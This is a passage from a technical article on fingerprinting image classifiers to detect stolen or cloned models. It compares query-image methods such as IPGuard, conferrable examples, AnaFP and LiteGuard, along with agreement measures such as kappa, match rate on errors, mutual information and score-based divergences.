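Those figures probably understate how well IPGuard works. Maho and colleagues replaced its search with a faster algorithm for making images that cross the boundary, which may have left the images too close to the boundary. In tests by Godinot and colleagues, IPGuard detected all the fine-tuned copies and 94% of the pruned ones, slightly more than the 91% detected using misclassified photos. They also improved IPGuard by about ten percentage points on one set of tests just by starting the search from photos that the source model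 gets wrong.

Cao and colleagues also tried sending images of pure noise, which a tester can make knowing only what image size the suspect accepts. They scored each method by taking the lower of two values at every possible threshold, the share of clones flagged and the share of independent models cleared, and averaging the results over all thresholds. A perfect method would score 1. Noise scored between 0.22 and 0.52 on the three image collections, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for boundary images.

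Noise also did poorly across different network designs in the GitHub experiment, so it is a last resort for a tester who has no suitable photos.

### Images that fool clones but not independent models

An image near the source model's boundary may not separate clones from independent models, so Lukas and colleagues optimize for that separation directly. They use *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some adversarial examples fool many unrelated classifiers in the same way. Lukas and colleagues look for *conferrable* ones, which fool the source model and its clones but not independent models.

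1. Train 18 clones on the source model's answers and 18 independent models on the true labels.
2. Combine the 36 networks into a single function that is high when the clones give the wrong label and the independent models don't.
3. Adjust the pixels of a photo to raise that function, while keeping every pixel within a small distance ε of its original value.
4. Score the result by multiplying the share of clones that give the wrong label by the share of independent models that don't. Keep the image if the score is at least 0.95.

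With 18 models of each kind, only a perfect result passes step 4, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.94.

The images were less reliable at distinguishing clones from independent models when tested on new models, which had not been used to make the images. When the limit on pixel changes was 1% of the full range, 85% of new clones gave the expected wrong label, but so did 42% of new independent models. With a limit of 15%, the figures were 98% and 75%, a larger increase for independent models than for clones.

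Many independent models misclassify these images in the same way, partly because the wrong label is often a class similar to the true one. Lukas and colleagues found that their altered CIFAR-10 images often led models to confuse cats with dogs or cars with trucks. A network that misclassifies a slightly distorted cat is likely to label it "dog" whether or not it is a clone. The tester can still use these images, but has to set the agreement threshold well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

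Lukas and colleagues compared their conferrable examples with IPGuard on ten unseen clones and independent models, using 100 images for each method. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen clone matches the source model more closely than a randomly chosen independent model does. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Conferrable examples scored 1.0 and IPGuard 0.63. The clones in this test were all extracted, and IPGuard's images fooled about 18% of them and 16% of the independent models, which left little difference to detect. But ten models are too few to show that a method never makes mistakes.

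The main drawback is having to train the 36 extra networks. That is manageable for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, but hardly practical for a company whose classifier took weeks to train. The method also depends on the practice clones resembling the real one. Most of these images don't fool networks trained to resist adversarial examples, even if those networks are clones.

### Two methods from 2026

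Yang and colleagues try to calculate how far past the boundary an image should lie, where IPGuard relies on trial and error. Their method, AnaFP, has four steps:

1. Choose training photos that the source model classifies correctly by a wide margin.
2. For each photo, find the smallest change δ that alters the source model's label.
3. Multiply the change by a stretch factor τ greater than 1, to push the image beyond the boundary.
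4. Record the label that the source model gives the stretched image.

The stretch factor has to satisfy two limits:

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. On the left, ε is the most that tampering with a stolen copy can shift any raw score, and *c* is how quickly the new label's lead over the old one grows as the image moves past the boundary. If τ is above this limit, a tampered copy should still give the new label. On the right, *m* is the smallest lead that independent models give the correct class on the original photo, and *L* is how fast their scores can change as the pixels change. If τ is below this limit, independent models should keep the original label. Both limits contain a 2 because the scores of two competing classes can move in opposite directions.

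Nobody can measure ε, *m* and *L* over all possible models, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six clones and six independent models. When they set *m* and *L* close to the worst values in that sample, no photo satisfied both limits. When they used the median values, they got 56 usable images. The formula would guarantee correct answers only if its quantities covered every model, so AnaFP is a sensible way to place images but doesn't provide that guarantee in practice.

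In tests on 120 clones and 120 independent models, AnaFP reached an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.723 and 0.802 for misclassified photos. On clones trained from the stolen model's outputs, its AUCs fell to 0.756 and 0.596. Like IPGuard, it needs only labels from the suspect model. Making its images for a ResNet-18 took 33 minutes, not counting the time to train the other models, while finding misclassified photos took 20 seconds.

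*LiteGuard* describes a method from the same research group that no longer uses the decision boundary. It trains 100 pairs, each consisting of an input image and a tiny classifier called a verifier. The verifier multiplies each number in a model's output by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the image's pixels and the verifier's weights together so that the score is high for the source model and its clones and low for independent models. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it all 100 images and averages the scores.

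Such training usually takes many example models, but LiteGuard can work with just the source model and one independent model. It adds snapshots saved while both were being trained, which require no extra training if the owner kept them. For CIFAR-100, the snapshots were saved every 20 passes through the data, starting at the 400th of 600.

With this minimal setup, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.936 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.708 for IPGuard and 0.676 for MetaV, an earlier method that trains one large verifier for all its images. The setup put MetaV at a disadvantage because it normally relies on many example models. On clones trained from the source model's outputs, LiteGuard's AUC fell to 0.786.

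LiteGuard's verifiers take the full list of scores as input, so the method doesn't suit a suspect that returns only a label. Its training also doesn't make the images look like photographs, so the suspect's operator may be able to filter them out easily. Conferrable examples are harder to spot. A detector that Lukas and colleagues trained to recognise them reached an AUC of only 0.67 for images with pixel changes of up to 2.5%. Unaltered photos are even harder to filter out, because the operator can't block them without also blocking ordinary customers.

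AUCs also tend to make detection look more reliable than it is. For AnaFP on CIFAR-10, the AUC of 0.756 on trained clones meant catching 80% of them while wrongly flagging 22% of independent models, which is far too many to support an accusation.

### How many images to send

With the 30/70 mix and labels only, Maho and colleagues detected 55.0% of altered copies with 20 queries, 83.4% with 50, 91.1% with 100 and 98.7% with 500. They needed about 160 queries to reach 95%.

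Godinot and colleagues found that most methods stopped improving after about 50 queries on one collection of test models and about 100 on another. This number depended more on the models being tested than on the method. Cao and colleagues likewise got almost no benefit from increasing the number of images in IPGuard from 100 to 10,000.

Sending four times as many images halves the sampling error, but it doesn't change how similar the models are. If some clones truly match the source model on 50% of such images and some independent models match it on 55%, the two groups overlap however precisely we measure those rates. Godinot and colleagues saw a large overlap like this in the collection where the gains flattened at 50 images. The altered copies that Maho and colleagues tested probably overlapped less with the unrelated networks, which would explain why extra queries kept helping.

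Some methods get worse with more queries. Detection rates for SAC and ModelDiff fell as the number of queries rose from 100 to 400. ModelDiff compares a model's outputs on each photo and on an altered version of it. Both methods represent a model by how its outputs on different images relate to one another. Godinot and colleagues suspect that, with more images, these patterns become similar for all models, clones or not.

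Three queries can be enough if the suspect is certain to be one of a known set of models. Maho and colleagues stored the answers of 1,081 networks and variants to 20,000 photos. They then chose each new photo according to the suspect's previous answers, to rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible. One photo was often enough to tell whether the suspect belonged to a particular network's family, although only about 0.3% of the photos could do this with a label alone. However, if someone has altered the stolen model in a way the stored set doesn't cover, one unexpected answer can eliminate the true source.

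For most testers, 100 to 200 well-chosen images are a reasonable start. If the result is still unclear, sending a different kind of image will probably help more than sending more of the same kind.

### Which images suit which access

The owner of the source model already has its weights, so the choice depends on what else is available.

| What the tester has | Images to send |
|---|---|
| Test photos with true labels | Photos the source model gets wrong, or the 30/70 mix if the comparison records only right and wrong answers |
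| Photos without true labels, and no other models | Random photos, about 200 |
| Many independent models for the same task | Photos on which those models disagree most |
| Very few photos, but scores from the suspect | Spliced photos |
| Labels only from the suspect, and enough computing power to train practice clones and independent models | AnaFP images or conferrable examples |
| Full scores from the suspect, and saved snapshots of the source model and at least one independent model | LiteGuard images |
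| No suitable photos | Noise |

Misclassified photos are usually the best images to start with, because they take almost no effort to collect and look like normal traffic. A tester who uses independent models to choose or make the images should measure the false-alarm rate on other independent models. Otherwise the measured rate will be too low, because the images were chosen or made to separate those particular models from the source.

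## Comparing labels

Every suspect returns at least a label for each image, so a tester can compare labels on any service. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 photos with known true labels to a source model, a clone and an independent model, and each of the three gets 80% of them right. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| | Clone | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Source model and suspect both right | 750 | 700 |
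| Only the source model wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Only the suspect wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same label | 120 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 30 | 60 |

The clone shares 150 of the source model's 200 errors, and the independent model shares 100.

### Raw agreement

The simplest measure is the share of images that get the same label from both models:

raw agreement = (images with the same label) / (all images)

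For the clone this is (750 + 120) / 1,000 = 87%, and for the independent model it is (700 + 40) / 1,000 = 74%.

Most of that agreement comes from photos that both models get right, so it rises with accuracy, and each task needs its own threshold. Raw agreement also makes accurate models look like clones. A perfect classifier would agree with this source model on the 800 photos that the source model gets right, or 80%, which is more than the independent model's 74%, even though it would repeat none of the source model's mistakes.

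### Correcting for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures as people do. Their measure, *error consistency*, records only whether each answer is right or wrong. It then applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

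Here p_obs is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong. The chance level, p_exp, is what two models with accuracies α and α′ would reach if their errors were unrelated:

p_exp = αα′ + (1 − α)(1 − α′)

In the example, p_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for both the clone and the independent model. The clone and the source model are both right or both wrong on 90% of the photos, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69. For the independent model, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.38. For the perfect classifier, κ is 0, as it should be.

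Two models can share errors because one copied the other or because some photos are hard for everyone, and kappa doesn't separate these causes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a suspect that repeats the source model's result with probability p and is otherwise right or wrong at random. If the two models are equally accurate, kappa is exactly p. Under this interpretation, the clone copied 69% of its results and the independent model copied 38%, although the independent model actually copied none.

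Two real independent models can have a kappa much higher than 0.38. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, using 160 pictures that looked like line drawings. The highest kappa between any two was 0.793, which is above the clone's 0.69. Those two networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, have different designs and very different depths.

Ordinary photos give similar results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the share of images on which two of these classifiers were both right or both wrong was about 0.25 above chance. For two models that are each 75% accurate, that would mean a kappa of about 0.67.

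Kappa also depends on how close the two models' accuracies are. Suppose a clone is 70% accurate on 1,000 images, repeating all 200 of the source model's errors and adding 100 of its own. Its kappa is 0.74, the highest possible for a model with that accuracy compared with this source. If either model makes no errors, kappa is zero or undefined.

Klein and colleagues show that this problem can be avoided by choosing images so that the reference model is right on exactly half of them. Kappa then equals the copying probability p, whatever the other model's accuracy. They recommend this for comparing classifiers with people, but someone testing for clones can do the same by using equal numbers of photos that the source model gets right and wrong. In the example, kappa would still be 0.69 for the clone and 0.38 for the independent model, but measuring it would take fewer photos.

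The number of photos matters because kappa is a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. Many times over, they draw a new sample of the same size from the tested images, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images. With 1,000 photos, the clone in the example would have an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.74 and the independent model one of 0.30 to 0.45. With 100 random photos, the intervals would overlap, at about 0.51 to 0.87 and 0.15 to 0.60.

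### Which wrong label

Two models could get the same 200 photos wrong, never once give the same wrong label, and still have a kappa of 1. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise error consistency for counting different wrong answers as agreement. They designed a replacement for language models and extended it to classifiers. When only labels are available, it has the same form as kappa, but p_obs becomes the raw agreement and the chance level becomes

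p_exp = αα′ + (1 − α)(1 − α′) / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. The division by C − 1 reflects the fact that two models guessing among many wrong labels would rarely pick the same one. With 1,000 classes, the clone scores 0.64 and the independent model 0.28. That is a slightly wider gap than kappa gives.

Another approach is to look only at the shared errors. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, describe two equally accurate systems, one of which takes bears for cats while the other takes them for books. Their measure, *misclassification agreement*, picks up this kind of difference. It is Cohen's kappa again, calculated on the labels that the two models give to the images both get wrong:

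MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of shared errors on which both models give the same wrong label, and p_e is the fraction expected by chance, given how often each model uses each label on those images. In the example, p_o is 120/150 = 80% for the clone and 40/100 = 40% for the independent model. If both models spread their wrong answers evenly over ten labels, p_e would be 10%, and misclassification agreement would be 0.78 for the clone and 0.33 for the independent model.

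Models can misclassify the same images but give them different wrong labels. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers with people on low-contrast images and found fairly high error consistency but low misclassification agreement. They also warn that misclassification agreement reveals little on easy images, because there are few errors to compare.

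A high p_o can mislead a tester when the suspect shares few errors with the source model. If both models misclassified only ten of the same images and gave the same wrong label on eight, p_o would be 80%, as high as the clone's, even though the suspect repeated only 8 of the source model's 200 mistakes.

Even when two models are wrong on many of the same questions and almost always give the same wrong answer, the result can be hard to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. The study found no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. An undisclosed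 link seems quite possible, but the answers alone don't show what it is.

### Match rate on errors

The *match rate on errors* is the share of all the source model's mistakes on which the suspect gives the same wrong label:

match rate on errors = (images where both give the same wrong label) / (images the source model gets wrong)

It is 120/200 = 60% for the clone and 40/200 = 20% for the independent model.

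The match rate is the share of the source model's errors on which the other model gives the same wrong label. The clone also misclassifies 75% of the images the source model gets wrong, and gives the same label as the source on 80% of those, so its match rate is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. For the independent model, the figures are 50% and 40%, which give a match rate of 0.20. The clone's match rate is three times as high because it is 1.5 times as likely to misclassify the same images and, when it does, twice as likely to give the same label. Kappa uses only the first of these differences, and misclassification agreement uses only the second.

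The match rate also leaves out the photos that do little to distinguish a clone from an independent model. On the 800 photos the source model gets right, the clone agrees with it 94% of the time and the independent model 88%. Those photos make up four fifths of the raw agreement score but contribute only 5 points of the 13-point gap between the two models. The other 8 points come from the 200 photos the source model gets wrong.

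The last column of the table shows roughly how many photos the suspect would have to label for a test to catch this clone 95% of the time and flag this independent model 5% of the time.

| Measure | Clone | Independent model | Photos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, random photos | 87% | 74% | 100 |
| Error consistency, random photos | 0.69 | 0.38 | 120 |
| Error consistency, source model wrong on half | 0.69 | 0.38 | 75 |
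| Match rate on errors | 60% | 20% | 15 |

Error consistency on random photos does slightly worse than raw agreement here. All three models are equally accurate, so correcting for accuracy doesn't help, and the error consistency score (kappa) doesn't reflect which wrong label each model gave.

Fifteen photos would not be enough in practice, because the calculation allows for luck in the choice of photos but not for differences among clones or among independent models, which can be large. It does show how much more a tester learns from each photo that the source model gets wrong. Misclassification agreement requires more photos, because the tester can't tell which errors the suspect shares until it has answered. To collect 15 shared errors, the tester would have to send the suspect about 20 of the source model's mistakes if it is a clone, or 30 if it is independent.

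A suspect's extra mistakes don't lower the match rate, which is useful because clones are often somewhat less accurate than their sources. The 70% accurate clone that repeated all 200 of the source model's errors would have a match rate of 100% if it also gave the same wrong labels, but its kappa couldn't exceed 0.74.

The advantage shrinks when there are few classes. A yes-or-no classifier has only one possible wrong answer for each image, so two models that are both wrong always agree. With the same numbers of shared errors, the match rates would be 75% and 50%. A tester of a yes-or-no classifier therefore needs more images and has a stronger reason to ask for confidence scores.

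### A test with one image

The Anna Karenina heuristic of Godinot and colleagues is a single-query version of the match rate on errors. The tester sends the suspect a random image that the source model gets wrong. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, the tester flags it as a clone, and otherwise clears it. In the example, the tester would flag the clone with probability 60% and the independent model with probability 20%.

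The heuristic always flags an unaltered leaked copy. For any other suspect, the lower limit on disagreement that Godinot and colleagues proved becomes a guarantee about how often the test clears it. As before, δ is the share of all images on which the two models' labels differ, and α and α′ are the accuracies of the source model and the suspect. Differences on images that the source model gets right can make up at most 1 − α′ of all images, the suspect's error rate. The other differences, at least δ − (1 − α′), fall on the source model's errors, and dividing by the source model's error rate gives the guarantee:

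P(suspect cleared) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

The independent model in the example differs from the source model on 26% of the photos, so the guarantee is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 30%. The true figure is 80%, because the independent model gives a different label on 160 of the 200 photos. The formula gives no guarantee for any suspect that is 80% accurate and differs from the source model on 20% of photos or fewer. For the clone, which differs on 13%, it gives −35%.

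The guarantee is so loose because it allows for all the suspect's errors to fall on photos the source model gets right. Here, half of the independent model's errors fall on photos the source model also gets wrong. The gap between the guarantee and the true value is exactly the share of the source model's errors that the suspect shares, here 100 out of 200, or 50 percentage points. The formula is therefore least helpful for independent models that share many errors with the source model, which are also the most at risk of a false accusation.

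A majority vote over 25 photos would flag the clone in the example about 85% of the time and the independent model about once in 2,500 trials. With 101 photos, it would flag the clone about 98% of the time.

A majority vote, though, sets a threshold of 50% on the match rate, and that choice is arbitrary. If a clone's true match rate is 45%, using more photos only makes the vote more certain to clear it. The formula guarantees that a long vote will clear a suspect only when it gives more than 50%. At these accuracies, that requires the models to differ on more than 30% of photos. The independent model differs on 26%, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the vote will clear it. A tester should therefore count the matches and compare the count with those of other independent models.

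Godinot and colleagues' experiments give better support for the method than the proof does. With 100 queries and a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected these shares of clones:

| Type of clone | Photos the source model gets wrong | Random photos |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked copies with reduced precision | 100% | 93% |
| Pruned leaked copies | 91% | 71% |
| Score clones | 78% | 46% |
| Label-only clones | 46% | 7% |

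The choice of photos matters most for extracted clones.

### Mutual information

Maho and colleagues measure how much the source model's results reveal about the suspect's. With labels only, they record each answer as right or wrong, as error consistency does. They then calculate the *mutual information*, in bits:

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of right and wrong. P(a, b) is the share of images with result a from the source model and b from the suspect, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares for each model separately. If the two sets of results are unrelated, I is zero. To turn it into a distance between 0 and 1, Maho and colleagues divide by the smaller of the two models' entropies and subtract from 1:

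D = 1 − I / min(H, H′)

In the example, each model is right 80% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The clone and the source model have 0.29 bits of mutual information, so the normalized value is 0.40 and the distance is 0.60. The independent model and the source have 0.09 bits, for a normalized value of 0.12 and a distance of 0.88. A tester flags suspects whose distance from the source is below a threshold.

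For equally accurate models that share more errors than chance would produce, this distance ranks suspects in the same order as kappa, because both depend only on the number of shared errors. Neither measure takes into account that the clone gave the same wrong label as the original 120 times.

Maho and colleagues chose mutual information because the tester doesn't know how a thief altered the model. They treat an altered copy's labels as the original's labels, each with some probability of having been changed. If the tester knew those probabilities, a standard result in statistics would give the best possible test. Since the tester doesn't, they use mutual information, which can be calculated with probabilities estimated from the labels.

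The method assumes that unrelated models give unrelated results, and Maho and colleagues checked this on their collection of altered ImageNet networks. Many unrelated pairs had distances well below 1 on random photos, because every model gets the easy photos right. The distances were closer to 1 on the photos that the networks disagreed on most.

### Why longer lists did not help

A top-3 or top-5 list contains more information than a label, so it should make clones easier to detect. Maho and colleagues found the opposite when the suspect could be an altered copy that the tester had never seen. To detect 95% of altered copies at 5% false alarms, they needed 160 queries with labels alone, 200 with top-3 lists and 250 with top-5 lists. The detection rates show the same pattern:

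| Queries | Label only | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.0% | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 91.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Maho and colleagues' explanation is that longer lists leave more probabilities to estimate. With 1,000 classes, there are far too many possible lists to count how often each pair occurs, so they reduce each list to one number, which is the position of the true class or 0 if that class isn't in the list. For photos without a true label, they use the class that most of their known models put first. A list of k classes then has k + 1 possible results, and a pair of models has (k + 1)² combinations. They therefore have to estimate 4 probabilities with labels alone, 16 with top-3 lists and 36 with top-5 lists from the same few photos.

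Poor estimates make unrelated models look related. By a standard approximation, two models with unrelated results will appear to share about k² / (1.39 L) bits by chance, where L is the number of photos and k is the length of each top-k list (1 for single labels). For 100 photos, that is 0.007 bits with labels, 0.06 with top-3 lists and 0.18 with top-5 lists. The top-5 figure is twice what the independent model in the example actually shares with the source model.

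The result is therefore better evidence about this distance than about top-k lists. Suppose the elephant in the Keras photo were an African elephant. ResNet50's top-3 list was "Indian elephant, tusker, African elephant", which the method would record as "3", the position of the correct label. It would also record "3" for a model that answered "lighthouse, candle, African elephant". The method thus discards the names and order of the wrong classes, which are the most distinctive part of the list.

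Longer lists did help in one version of the test, where the tester suspected a particular kind of alteration, such as pruning, and compared the suspect classifier with a known copy altered in that way. With 50 queries, the test detected 91.3% of such copies using top-3 lists and 84.7% using labels alone. With 100 queries, the two detection rates were about equal.

Longer lists are much more useful when the suspect is certain to be one of the models the tester already has, because the tester can then compare whole lists without estimating probabilities. The share of photos that can confirm a suspected family in a single query rises from about 0.3% with labels to about 5% with top-3 lists and 21% with top-5 lists.

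The difference is even clearer when the tester has no particular family in mind and wants to know which of 35 networks the suspect came from. One photo was enough for 90% of the families with top-5 lists, but is rarely enough with labels. Maho and colleagues explain that, to tell all 35 networks apart at once, the photo would have to get 35 different labels, so at least 34 of the networks would be wrong about it. That can't happen often when the networks are over 70% accurate. The lower ranks have no such limit, because training pushes every network towards the same first answer but does little to fix the order of the rest.

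This advantage disappears once the suspect may be an unknown variant. Maho and colleagues gave the tester 30 known networks and asked which one the suspect came from, using the mutual-information distance and 100 queries. The tester identified the correct network 81.3% of the time with labels alone, 37.6% with top-3 lists and 48.0% with top-5 lists. A tester who has only labels and lists and suspects an altered copy should probably start with the match rate on errors and use the lower ranks as additional evidence.

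## Comparing confidence scores

A top-k list shows which classes came second and third, and confidence scores also show how far behind they were. Another network could rank the elephant photo's three classes in the same order as ResNet50 but score tusker five times as high as African elephant, whereas ResNet50 scores it 1.8 times as high. A tester who has scores can therefore get evidence even from photos that both models classify correctly.

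Unrelated models also agree to some extent about the losing classes, because any good classifier will treat some classes as similar. Nearly every network will score "tusker" higher than "candle" for an image of an elephant. This agreement can be strong, as with the separately trained digit classifiers that had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on noise. Comparing scores therefore requires a baseline from independent models, just as comparing labels does.

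### Measures for a single image

Let p₁, …, p_C be the source model's scores for the C classes on one image, and let q₁, …, q_C be the suspect model's scores. A tester can compare the two sets of scores in several ways, then average the result over all the images.

- *Mean absolute difference* is Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| / C. It ignores proportions. A drop from 0.80 to 0.75 counts as much as a drop from 0.06 to 0.01, although the second is a sixfold change.
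- *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). It compares ratios, but it weights each one by the source model's score, so the classes with the lowest scores hardly count. It is infinite if the suspect gives zero to any class that the source model doesn't. Swapping the two models also changes the result.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* fixes the last two problems. The tester averages the two sets of scores to get a midpoint m, then takes the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from p to m and from q to m. The result is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. High-scoring classes still dominate it.
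- *Cosine similarity* is Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²). It treats the scores as two arrows and measures the angle between them. When both models are confident of the same class, it is close to 1 whatever happens among the other classes.
- *Spearman rank correlation* is 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (C(C² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that the two models give to class i. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores. With 1,000 classes, it also depends mostly on the order of hundreds of classes that neither model considers likely, so it makes sense to limit it to the source model's top ten or so.

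*Copy, Right?*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, presents DeepJudge, a testing tool that averages Jensen-Shannon divergence over adversarial examples made from the source model. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.16 for copies with all layers fine-tuned, 0.44 for clones extracted with the Knockoff Nets method, and about 0.6 for independent models of the same design.

Those large gaps don't prove that the scores for classes below the top one helped detect clones. The source model misclassified nearly all of these images, while the independent models classified more than 90% of them correctly. The independent models therefore usually disagreed with the source model about the top class, which alone would produce a high divergence.

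### Rescaled scores

A neural network converts its raw scores, written here as zᵢ, into confidence scores with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Raising it evens out the scores, and lowering it makes the top class more dominant. An operator can change it quickly without retraining the model. One legitimate reason to do so is calibration, which aims to make predictions with a score of 0.80 correct about 80% of the time.

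Suppose the source model gives three classes scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a thief runs a leaked copy at temperature 2. Temperature 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of each score and dividing by the sum of the square roots. The square roots are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, which add up to 1.505, so the new scores are about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15.

The scores are in the same order as before. The ratio of the first score to the second has fallen from 5.33 to 2.31, and its logarithm has halved, from 1.67 to 0.84. The log-ratio of every other pair of classes has halved too.

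In contrast to the rescaled copy, suppose an independent model gives the three classes scores of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Its top score is the same as the source model's, but it ranks the other two classes in the opposite order.

| Measure | Rescaled copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.137 | 0.067 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.028 | 0.026 |
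| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Three of the five measures put the independent model closer to the source than the stolen copy is. Kullback-Leibler divergence ranks the two correctly, but only by a very small margin. The rescaling doesn't change the Spearman correlation.

With many classes, the distortion can be worse. The 997 lowest-ranked classes for the elephant photo have a total score of about 0.0001. At temperature 2, that total could rise to as much as 0.17, because taking square roots increases the smallest scores by the largest factor.

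Spearman correlation is unaffected by temperature because it ignores the gaps between scores, but this means it can't distinguish 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One way to include the gaps is to take the logarithm of every score and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two models' logarithms. Temperature divides every difference between the logarithms by the same number, so a rescaled copy still has a correlation of exactly 1 with the original. The independent model in the example has a correlation of 0.69. Very small scores have very large negative logarithms, so this method also works best on the top few classes.

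In the GitHub experiment, Farmahinifarahani and Lopes used Spearman correlation to compare how the models ranked the *images* for each class, and temperature can change that order. For example, if one photo gets 0.50 for "elephant", with the rest split evenly between two other classes, and another gets 0.49, with the rest on one other class, then at temperature 2 their elephant scores become 0.41 and 0.495, and the second photo ranks higher.

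### Incomplete or mismatched scores

Many services round their scores. Rounded to two decimals, the elephant photo's scores are 0.83, 0.11, 0.06 and 997 zeros. Kullback-Leibler divergence is then infinite unless the tester replaces the zeros with some small number, and most classes are tied in a rank correlation over all of them. The tester can fix this by rounding the source model's scores in the same way and leaving out classes that round to zero in both models. Ratios between small scores remain unreliable, since a score shown as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Rounding affects the comparison least on photos where the source model spreads its score over several classes.

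Other services return only part of the list. Google Cloud, for example, returns ten classes by default. A missing class still gives some information, because its score can't be higher than the lowest one shown. A tester who compares only the classes that appear in both lists loses this information and can get a misleading result. If two top-ten lists share only two classes, for instance, their Spearman correlation must be 1 or −1. It is safer to cut the source model's list to the same length and also count how many classes the two lists share.

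An operator may also adjust classes separately. If the third class in the earlier example is much more common among the operator's customers, the operator might multiply its score by four and rescale the scores to sum to one. The leaked copy then gives 0.70, 0.13 and 0.17. The second and third classes have swapped ranks, so the Spearman correlation falls to 0.50, the same as for the independent model.

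If an adjustment multiplies a class's score by the same factor on every image, the tester can remove it before comparing the models. For each model, the tester subtracts from each log-score that class's average log-score over all the images. This cancels the factor and leaves the variation from image to image.

The two models may order, name or divide their classes differently. "Indian elephant" and "Asian elephant" are easy to match by hand. If the suspect has a single class "dog" where the source model has 120 breeds, the tester can add up the source model's scores for the breeds. If the operator has replaced the names with codes, the tester can pair each source class with the code the suspect most often ranks first on the same photos. Choosing the best fit makes any suspect appear more similar to the source, even an innocent one, so the tester has to pair the independent models' classes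 the same way.

These comparisons don't work when the suspect classifier performs a different task. Chen and colleagues retrained a ten-class CIFAR-10 model to recognise five classes from a dataset of house numbers, and could no longer calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence because the two models' lists of scores had different lengths.

### Comparing tables of similarities

SAC, short for "sample correlation", avoids matching the classes. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, start from the idea that if the source model gives two images similar scores, a clone will probably give those two images similar scores as well. The method has four steps:

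1. Choose *n* images. One version of SAC uses photos that both the source model and several practice clones misclassify. Another uses spliced photographs made with CutMix.
2. Run the source model on all of them. For every pair of images, calculate the cosine similarity between the source model's two sets of scores. This gives a table with *n* rows and *n* columns.
3. Make the same kind of table from the suspect's scores.
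4. Subtract one table from the other, add up the absolute differences and divide by *n*². Flag the suspect if the result is below a threshold.

The cosine in step 2 always compares outputs from the same model, never the source model's "elephant" score with a score from the suspect. The two tables can therefore be compared whatever the names, order or number of the suspect's classes.

Suppose a source model has three classes and scores image A as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), image B as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and image C as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A thief retrains a leaked copy for a job with two classes quite different from the original three. The copy scores the same images as (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). An independent model for the new job scores them as (0.9, 0.1), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4).

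| Pair of images | Source model | Retrained copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| A and C | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| B and C | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Distance from source model | – | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The copy still treats A and B as alike and C as the odd one out. (Each pair appears twice in the full table, and the diagonal is always 1, so the distance is twice the sum of the differences divided by nine.)

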